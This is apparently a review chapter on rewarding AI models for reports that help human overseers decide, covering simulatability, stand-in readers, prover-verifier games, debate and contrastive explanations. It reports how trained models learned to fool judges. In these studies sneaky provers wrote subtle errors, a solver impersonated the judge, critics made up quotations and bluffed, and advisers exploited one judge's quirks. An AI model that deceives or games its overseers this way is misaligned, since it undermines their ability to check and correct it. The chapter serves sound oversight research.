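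The researchers asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five models standing in for human readers then predicted the model's answer for another patient who differed in one or two characteristics. Across 7,000 such pairs, explanations raised the stand-ins' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five stand-ins predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

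They also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains of 30% to 36%, and the substitutes produced 28% to 33%. Mayne and colleagues stress this difference, which was small but present in all five model families, as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. For a trainer, it is more worrying that the substitutes produced roughly nine tenths of the gain, though the model that wrote them had no access to how the answer arose. A high gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation gives the model's real reasons.

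Subtracting the baseline gives a better measure of how much a report helps, but it does not by itself improve training. The baseline is the stand-in's accuracy without the report, which is the same for every report on a case, so subtracting it does not change how the reports rank. If Stand-in 1 gets 93% right unaided, every report's score drops by 93 points, and the reports still score almost the same as each other.

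The baseline is more useful for choosing cases. When Hase and Potts trained on general follow-up questions, they kept only those on which the model and the stand-in disagreed about the right answer, so the stand-in needed the model's reasoning to predict the model's answer. They also weighted each example by whether the reasoning had corrected the stand-in's prediction or made it wrong. A developer who trains reports could similarly keep the cases that the stand-in can't judge from the recommendation alone. People should also judge some of those cases, since they may confuse only the stand-in.

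### Stand-ins that know more than the overseer

A language model has been trained on far more medical, legal and accounting text than most overseers have read. If a report says a blood sample was "haemolysed", a model standing in for a hospital manager may reject the test result, while the manager would skip over the word. Training would then reward specialist shorthand that the actual reader doesn't understand.

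Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, encountered a related problem with human readers. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a person will expect it to say that pigs can too. But a model that doesn't classify pigs as omnivores could answer no without contradicting itself. Chen and colleagues told readers to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. This rule is reasonable but hard to enforce. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that researchers can't easily ensure that people predict a model's answers from its explanation rather than from their own knowledge of the world. Human tests therefore also need the no-explanation baseline.

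A stand-in should lack only what the overseer will lack. A developer can withhold documents from it but can't remove its knowledge of medicine. A smaller model knows less, but it may also be worse than the overseer at following an argument. Withholding documents is also risky, as the missing passages in the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed.

The mismatch can also change as training goes on. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, give a simple way to track it, though their automatic readers were programs that extract answers to mathematics problems, not language models. They define a reader's bias as the share of all answers that it wrongly credits minus the share that it wrongly rejects. Then

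gain according to the reader − gain according to people = change in the reader's bias.

A small model's score rose from 11.1% to 75.4% during training when a strict program counted only answers that followed a particular marker. The score rose by 4.6 points under a more lenient program that also accepted answers elsewhere in the text. Most of the apparent progress was the model learning where to put its answer. In the three settings where people checked the answers, the gains were also larger when measured by a format-sensitive program than by the people.

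In that case the program had undercounted right answers at the start, which is fairly harmless. With a stand-in reader, the same formula could reveal that training had produced reports that help the stand-in but not people, which is worse. Comparing the stand-in with people before training can't detect this, because those reports don't exist yet.

### Explanations that sound right and explanations that predict

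Simulatability is much more practical as a training reward than decision correctness. A developer can check whether a reader predicted a model correctly just by running the model, while rewarding correct decisions requires someone to know the right answer.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into two measures. They asked GPT-4, for example, whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was sensible but gave the reader a false idea of the model.

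For each explanation, the researchers had language models write follow-up questions and discarded those that a reader could not answer from the explanation. Let C be the set that remains. Then

precision = the share of questions in C on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions in C.

An explanation needs both generality and precision. "This sandwich contains pork" may be precise but applies to few other cases, while a rule about all food in Morocco applies to many but may often be wrong. Generality and precision were almost uncorrelated across the explanations tested.

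On factual yes-or-no questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give about 50%. To check the measure, the researchers forced a model to defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

They also had people rate each explanation's *plausibility*, meaning how factually correct and logical it seemed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each explained every question twice, once before answering and once after. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across the four explanations. The average was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method. They conclude that training for human approval, as in RLHF, may not make explanations more predictive.

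They argue that noise can't explain a correlation as low as 0.02, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. That addresses noise in the ratings but not in precision, which was measured on only a handful of questions per explanation. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.02. Still, nothing in the data suggests that it is strong, and nobody had yet trained these explanations to sound plausible.

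### Training a model to be predictable

Chen and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning on a stand-in model's predictions as a next step, and two groups have since tried it. Hase and Potts put misleading hints into questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A stand-in read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would have answered without the hint. Training rewarded reasoning that admitted the hint's influence when there was one and didn't claim any when there wasn't. A score that combines both abilities rose by about 35 points. On general follow-up questions, where no single admission is enough to predict the answer, the stand-in's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one.

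Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, released in June 2026, trained models to describe their own general behaviour. The model answers a question about itself, giving an explanation e, and separately responds to an actual request, giving a behaviour b. It doesn't see either text while writing the other. A consistency function φ scores how well the explanation predicts the behaviour, and training maximises

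E[ φ(e, b) ].

A developer can raise this score by training the model to describe its behaviour more accurately (*explanation training*), to behave more like it says it does (*behaviour training*), or to do some of both.

In the first task, the researchers taught a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and bias. They told it the biases of 50, and for 40 of the others they trained it to state a bias that matched its own sequences. The reward was the log score of the stated bias on one of these sequences. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than always giving the average. On the ten coins left out of this training, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

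The second task was about refusing harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote a rule of two or three sentences describing how it handled a category of requests, such as those that might elicit hate speech. A jury of eight language-model judges then decided whether its actual response followed the rule. Each judge was deliberately given a different ethical outlook, because judges with different values should agree on how to interpret a rule only if it is precise.

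Pres and colleagues tested the result with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been on the jury. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without the model's explanation. Explanation training raised the normalised gain from −0.09 to 0.81. In another test, Gemini wrote requests that the model would refuse if it followed its stated rule. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after. This is good evidence that the explanations became useful to readers in general, not just the jury, although no people took part.

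Behaviour training cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalised gain fell to −0.29 because the stated rules stayed vague while the behaviour changed. Mixed training gave a normalised gain of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5%.

Models could also earn the reward with vague rules. They tended to drift towards claiming that they always followed the principle "be safe", which is compatible with almost any response. Pres and colleagues countered this by requiring the model to name what it would and would not write, and by penalising needless refusals. Their training also needed both requests the model would answer and requests it would refuse. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied so readily that there were few refusals to test its rules against, and vague rules scored as well as specific ones.

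### Knowing what a model will do and whether it should

One published example shows that a predictive explanation can be very different from one that supports a good decision. A user asks the model to read university applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and to flag candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with traditional values. Before training, the model's stated rule was that it would not promote discrimination, yet it offered to do the analysis. None of the eight judges found the offer consistent with the rule.

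After explanation training, the model still complied with the request, but its stated rule was now only that it would not write things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives or the home addresses of public figures. All eight judges found its compliance consistent with this rule. A reader can now predict from the rule that the model will help screen the applicants, but she can't learn from it that the model shouldn't.

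A report to an overseer can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent asks to delete some backups and explains, "I delete backups older than 30 days whenever the disk is more than 90% full." If that is true, the overseer can predict what the agent will delete next month, but she still can't tell whether to approve today's request. Now suppose the agent instead explains, "Two of these backups hold the only copies of the March payroll." She would reject the request, though she would have little idea what the agent will do tomorrow. A simulatability reward would strongly favour the first explanation, and a decision reward would strongly favour the second.

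Hase and Potts acknowledge this limit. Their method does not favor any particular evidence for a model to rely on, so a model trained with it may keep deferring to professors as long as it discloses this in its reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise treats faithfulness to the model and usefulness for the reader's goal as separate qualities, and argues that explanations need both.

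Prediction does help an overseer who already knows what ought to happen. A database administrator who remembers where the payroll files are would see what was wrong with the 30-day rule. Prediction also helps with decisions about standing permissions, such as whether the agent may delete backups without asking, because the rule the agent follows matters more there than the facts of one request. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but a developer who knows about it can see where the model will go wrong.

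### Comparing stand-ins with people

Few studies have directly compared model readers with human readers. Chen and colleagues did so before using GPT-4 in place of people in part of their study. Readers saw a model's explanation and judged what it implied about that model's answer to a follow-up question. The table shows the readers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

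| Task being explained | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual yes-or-no questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing the reply that people prefer | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The choice of model to replace the human reader matters, because GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, and GPT-3 did not. On the task about preferred replies, this was a low standard, since people agreed with one another only a little more than chance would predict.

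The setting also made people easy to imitate, because they had passed an entrance test and followed written instructions to judge what the explanation logically implied. Hurried overseers who skim, trust a confident tone or get bored would be harder to imitate. Training depends on whether people and GPT-4 respond alike to a change in the explanation, and the comparison did not test this. Liang and colleagues' check of their simulated shopper against people does not answer that question either.

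A developer could answer this question with a modest amount of people's time. In the invented example at the start of this section, people decided correctly 13 points more often with the report that named the best alternative than with the one-sided report. With 200 human decisions after each kind of report, the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points either way, which is small enough to rule out Stand-in 1 (a difference of 1 point) and Stand-in 2 (−8 points). At three minutes per decision, the test would take 20 hours, and repeating it on reports from the trained model would take another 20.

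## Training against an opponent

A stand-in reader that never changes keeps the same weaknesses, and a model trained against it for long enough will probably find some of them. One response is to keep the reward for convincing the reader but train a second writer to work against the first. This opponent can write convincing errors that teach the reader what to reject, or it can argue to the reader against the first writer's report. The aim in both cases is to make being right the easiest way to convince the reader.

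### A helpful writer and a sneaky writer

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems *legible*, meaning that a reader can easily check whether they are correct. To do this, they used an opponent that writes convincing errors.

The game has two players, both from the GPT-4 family. The *prover* writes a solution, and the *verifier* scores how likely it is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier's pretraining used a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The prover is instructed to get the verifier to accept either a correct solution (the helpful role) or a wrong one (the sneaky role).

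Each round goes as follows:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. At the start these all come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of every earlier round.
2. They train a fresh prover by reinforcement learning against that verifier, assigning the two roles at random.
3. The new prover's solutions, helpful and sneaky, join the pool for the next verifier.

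Only the pool of solutions carries over between rounds. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions in nearly the same way as a reward model in RLHF, except that it learns which solution is correct instead of which one people preferred.

The prover's reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution fits its role if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role.

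| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| More convincing than average, fits the role | V′ |
| More convincing than average, does not fit the role | −V′ |
| No more convincing than average | −1 |

This rule can penalise a helpful prover less for a mildly convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritised convincingness. They also tried a reward of −2 for any solution that did not fit the prover's role, and the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style. They suspect the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

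The helpful prover's reward resembles a decision reward, since the prover gains when the verifier accepts a correct solution and loses when the verifier accepts a wrong one. But a reader who rejects a wrong solution has also decided correctly, so a decision reward would give the prover the full score for that solution, whereas this game gives it −1. The game teaches a model to find right answers and make them easy to check, but does not reward it for revealing the weak point of an answer it cannot improve.

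### What happened over the rounds

Within each round, the prover became more convincing in both roles. In the early rounds it soon found wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones, but this took more and more training in later rounds. The researchers also attacked the finished verifiers with new provers that played only the sneaky role. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps they tried.

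The errors also became subtler. In one late example, Tom and Jerry need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky solution's only mistake is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and has Tom and Jerry pay $100 each instead of $75.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

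### What people could check

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It was the most accurate of their models, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

Seventy-five contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. They judged the correctness-only prover's solutions less accurately and more slowly than the untrained model's. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end they did about as well as they had with the untrained model, although the helpful prover solved many more problems, so the game preserved legibility but did not improve it.

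People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. This was a pilot study with only 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue may explain the fall. If the fall is real, it suggests that errors that fool a small verifier also fool people. A developer would want such errors in the training examples for a verifier that stands in for human readers. The fall would also mean that training had made the model better at deceiving people, since the helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different instructions.

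The same pilot included a version without roles, in which the prover was rewarded only with the verifier's score and each new verifier was trained on the previous provers' mistakes. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not judge the solutions significantly more accurately. This is weak evidence that retraining the verifier is not enough unless the prover is also rewarded for being correct.

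The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss from training for legibility a *legibility tax*. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a readable argument. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea with a "translator" model that rewrites a fixed solver's solutions in a form that a weaker system can check.

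The game also requires the right answer to every training problem, as a decision reward does. Kirchner and colleagues hope legibility will carry over from subjects with known answers to subjects without them, but they trained on one set of easy problems and did not test this.

### Two advisers or one

Debate needs no answer key during training. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer assigned to it, which is wrong in half the cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and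 the same is true of the overseer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared the two on QuALITY, the reading task that Wen and colleagues also used. The arguing models could read the whole story, but the judges could see only the parts of it that the models quoted, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Transcripts had the same word limit in both conditions.

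| Judges | No help | One model argues | Two models argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who chose the wrong answer with a single adviser had usually failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed the adviser. In debates, mistakes usually happened because the model defending the right answer picked weak quotations.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. They also warned that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and few real advisers are wrong that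 often.

They therefore ran versions in which the model chose its own answer. A single adviser convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge followed the model's choice slightly less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong. This comparison is the closest to an overseer deciding whether to accept a recommendation, and it shows that the opponent lowered the false positive rate by more than it raised the rate of rejecting good advice.

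### What a debater earns

A debater is rewarded for winning, not for the judge's accuracy. An accurate verdict means a win for the debater defending the right answer and a loss for its opponent. When two copies of a model debate each other, exactly one wins, so their average reward is one half whether the judge is always right or only guessing. Training improves the judge's accuracy only if it helps the debater with the right answer more than it helps the opponent.

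Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They gave each model one rating for defending right answers, E_right, and another for defending wrong ones, E_wrong. When a model debates a copy of itself, the ratings imply that the judge is correct with probability

1 / ( 1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400) ).

Suppose E_right is 100 points higher than E_wrong (an invented figure), so the judge is right 64% of the time. If training adds 300 points to both ratings, the debater becomes far more persuasive but the judge's accuracy stays at 64%. If training adds 300 points to E_right and only 200 to E_wrong, the judge's accuracy rises to 76%.

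Across 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer, and judges of their debates were more accurate. The researchers made some debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The same method also made single advisers, who had no opponent, more persuasive, but their judges became less accurate.

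The arithmetic for a single adviser explains why this can happen. If the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, and half the answers are right, then

adviser's success = (a + b)/2

judge's accuracy = (1 + a − b)/2.

An adviser who always succeeds has a = b = 1, which leaves the judge at 50%.

A debater that chooses its own answer has a reason to choose correctly if the judge usually sides with the truth. If the judge picks the right side with probability q, defending the right answer wins with probability q and defending the wrong one wins with probability 1 − q. Choosing the right answer therefore raises the chance of winning by 2q − 1, which is 0.76 for a judge who is right 88% of the time and only 0.10 for one who is right 55% of the time. On any kind of question where the judge usually picks the wrong side, rewarding the model for winning trains it to give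 wrong answers.

### Training debaters to win

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate on the QuALITY task. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's answer at the end of the debate. They first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4, on human verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with single advisers 72% of the time.

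Training raised the model's estimated win rate against an average opponent from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, although the debaters were not rewarded for accuracy. Training single advisers raised the rate at which they convinced the judge from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate.

Debaters and advisers also learned different habits in training. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained advisers seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated their earlier quotations. Debaters who did well with the training judge did equally well with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, but this was much less true of advisers. Arnesen and colleagues infer that the advisers had learned to exploit one judge's quirks.

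They also tested why hearing two sides helps, by showing the judge the speeches of single advisers in different combinations.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points come from hearing the case for both answers, before either side has seen the other's argument. Replies seem to add little, and debates with one speech per side did as well as longer ones. Perhaps an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at rebuttal, and stronger models would gain more from it.

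### A critic inside reinforcement learning

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that their mathematics model learned to fool its judge when the judge's verdict was its only reward. They also trained it with a critic, using the same network for both roles. The solver wrote a solution and received a reward of r, the share of eight verdicts in its favour. The critic argued that the solution was wrong and received 1 − r. The judge stayed fixed, and training did not use the correct answers.

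The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The larger benefit of the critic was that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so she would not know when to stop training without the critic.

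The critic also changed the solver's tactics. Without one, the solver learned to insert text impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The researchers did not see this behaviour late in training when a critic was present.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrain them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. They had also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but critics rarely did so by the end, because they were rewarded only for verdicts against the solver. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations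 and bluffed. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

The paper describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also found that the solver became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Training can therefore improve the solutions while making the criticism of them less honest. This may not matter to a developer who wants only a better solver, but it should matter to one who plans to show the critic's text to an overseer.

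One possible fix is to reward the critic for the judge's accuracy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this on a fixed set of solutions, rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. This is a decision reward with a model as the reader. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. A decision reward can therefore target the right outcome and still be hard to learn from if good arguments seldom change the reader's mind.

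### Whether the better arguer wins

The main objection to debate is that a judge may reward skill in argument regardless of which side is right. There is good evidence that this happens with a single adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. That gives little protection, because people were at least 90% confident in just 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong. True claims also had a smaller advantage when models argued than when people did.

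Those people heard only one side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with a recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements before and after reading. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

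The debate group's low starting point makes the gain look larger than it is. Judges who forgot their earlier answers and guessed at random would have gone from 41% to 50% on average. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged debates, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance. The experiment shows that debate can get people to give up wrong beliefs, but gives weaker evidence that it leads them to correct ones.

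Debate did not consistently help model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The reverse was true in diverse panels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

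The strongest results against the objection come from the reading task, where judges could rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. Verified quotations let a debater win by knowing the text better, whereas a judge with nothing to check has to go by how the arguments sound. An opponent should help an overseer in the same way if it can point to a log entry or a contract clause that she can open herself. There may be no such record to check if the dispute is about a forecast, such as whether a supplier will still be solvent next year.

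The evidence on people is also indirect. Arnesen and colleagues and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues both trained and tested their debaters with model judges. In the other two debate experiments, people read arguments from models that researchers had prompted but not trained to debate, though Khan and colleagues also selected for persuasiveness. Training could make a debater more informative to people, as it did for the model judge on the reading task, or teach it to bluff them, as the critic bluffed the weakened judge.

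## A reward for informative contrastive reports

A debate presents the overseer with the case for each of two options. A single report can do something similar by explaining why the agent recommends one option over another. People usually want this from an explanation, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it improves their decisions.

### Pilates rather than weights

Buçinca and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions*, which calls one-sided explanations "unilateral". Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these, Natalie, is 62 and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. The unilateral explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that people do it indoors and in groups, as Natalie prefers. The contrastive explanation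 says that many people would choose resistance training for her and that it may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for her flexibility.

The researchers predicted the foil (here, resistance training) by recording what people chose without help and fitting a simple model to their choices. The foil was the wrong exercise that this model ranked highest, so it was the mistake people were most likely to make. A program then compared the foil with the right exercise on intensity, goals and preferences, and kept only the differences, including any that favoured the foil. GPT-4 turned these differences into prose.

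The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured what they had learned.

| Explanation | Correct afterwards, without AI | Correct with AI | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
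| Contrastive, foil is the person's own first answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People learned about a third of a standard deviation more from contrast with a predicted foil than from unilateral explanations (d = 0.35, p = 0.02). Their decisions at the time were no better, and they accepted just as many wrong recommendations. On the last five questions, a group that had no help scored 32% and a group given random foils scored 41%. The evidence that people learn more from predicted foils than from random ones is suggestive at best (p = 0.09), perhaps because most of the seven exercises were reasonable for most of the characters.

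The design may explain why contrast did not help people catch errors. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the most likely human mistake, and the foil was the second most likely. The explanation therefore compared two wrong answers, so even a reader who weighed them carefully would have picked a wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing a foil that is better than the recommendation.

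### Arguments for and against

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the foil was sometimes the right answer. Crowdworkers judged the truth of claims that were written to fool people. One group read ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. Another read two paragraphs by ChatGPT, one for the claim and one against it. The first two columns of this table come from the study. The last two are weighted averages of the first two, assuming people would behave the same way if the AI were wrong more often.

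| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Average, AI right 78% of the time | Average, AI right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% | 73.5% | 66.5% |

ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, and at that rate the one-sided explanation is better. The two-sided explanation is better when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. But each group had only 16 people, and the two-sided version also left out the verdict, which may have caused some or all of the difference. On both averages, plain passages did slightly better than the two-sided arguments, although they were two points behind when the AI was wrong. One reason may be that ChatGPT invented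 facts for the side it had to defend. For example, to support a false claim about a baseball manager, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins, when he actually ranked fifth.

In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), 178 participants still saw a model's verdict as they judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. Some participants saw the words that had influenced the model. Others also saw that a second model disagreed, along with the words that had influenced it. The second group accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations, but its overall accuracy was not significantly different. If accuracy really stayed the same, people must have rejected one more correct recommendation for every extra error they caught. Showing evidence for and against from a single model worked less well than showing a second model's disagreement.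 People also reported the least trust in the AI when they saw the disagreement, so a reward based on trust ratings would probably have discouraged the version that helped people catch the most errors.

Other results are less favourable. In the review-judging experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explanations that covered both possible labels lowered accuracy on beer reviews by two points. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed a more radical change, evaluative AI, which supplies evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to explore and need not recommend any of them. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that such evidence made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than a recommendation did, though they also ignored good advice slightly more often. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI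 Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its system showed the evidence only on request, and people made little use of it.

These findings may be consistent if contrast helps when it lets the reader see that the recommendation is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme case from a maze task, in which participants accepted none of the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made its mistake obvious. Neither a comparison of two wrong exercises nor evidence that nobody opens can have that effect.

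### The success of the bare verdict

A decision reward probably won't produce the useful kind of contrast by itself if the AI is usually right, because the reader can then score well by following the AI's answers. The AI in the exercise study was right on 10 of the 14 questions, so anyone who copied it would have scored 71%. People who read its explanations scored 56% to 58%. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had people judge how well tutors praised their students, and in most conditions the judges scored below the 80% that the AI achieved alone.

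*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. Participants got 37.0% of the answers right by themselves, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also reading its explanation. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy.

Explanations can raise accuracy without helping people judge the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but it found no measurable difference between their effect on how often people followed right advice and their effect on how often people followed wrong advice. If people follow both more often by the same amount, accuracy rises whenever the AI is right more often than wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found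 that people who read explanations relied on the AI more, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and that their accuracy hardly changed.

A model rewarded for correct decisions under such conditions could earn most of its reward by writing "Approve this" or any other text that gives away the answer. In the exercise study, a decision reward would have slightly favored the unilateral explanations, 58% to 56%, although people learned more from the contrastive ones.

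### A candidate reward

The parts of a better reward already exist in separate experiments. This section proposes combining them, and no published study appears to have trained a model this way.

The method starts with cases for which experts have identified the best option. It pairs that option with the wrong option people most often choose, and a coin toss decides which of the two the report must recommend, with the other as the foil. The recommendation therefore has a 50% chance of being right in every case, so readers can't judge from the recommendation alone whether to accept it.

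Debate researchers already assign answers to single advisers in this way. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) did so with claims about COVID-19 to test the advisers, whereas here the assignments would supply the reward.

Let v be the verdict alone, such as "The agent recommends supplier A." In the notation used earlier, the core of the reward for a report z is

gain = E[ u( d(x, z), y ) ] − E[ u( d(x, v), y ) ],

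the decision score after the report minus the score after the verdict alone. This is the behavioural value that Guo and colleagues define, measured on cases where obedience doesn't pay. The table scores the overseer by her share of correct decisions and assumes that she would accept everything if she saw only the verdict.

| How the overseer responds to the report | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Score, half wrong | Gain | Score, 95% right |
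|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 95% |
| Is equally wary of everything | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0 | 59% |
| Tells many of them apart | 95% | 40% | 77.5% | 27.5 points | 93.25% |

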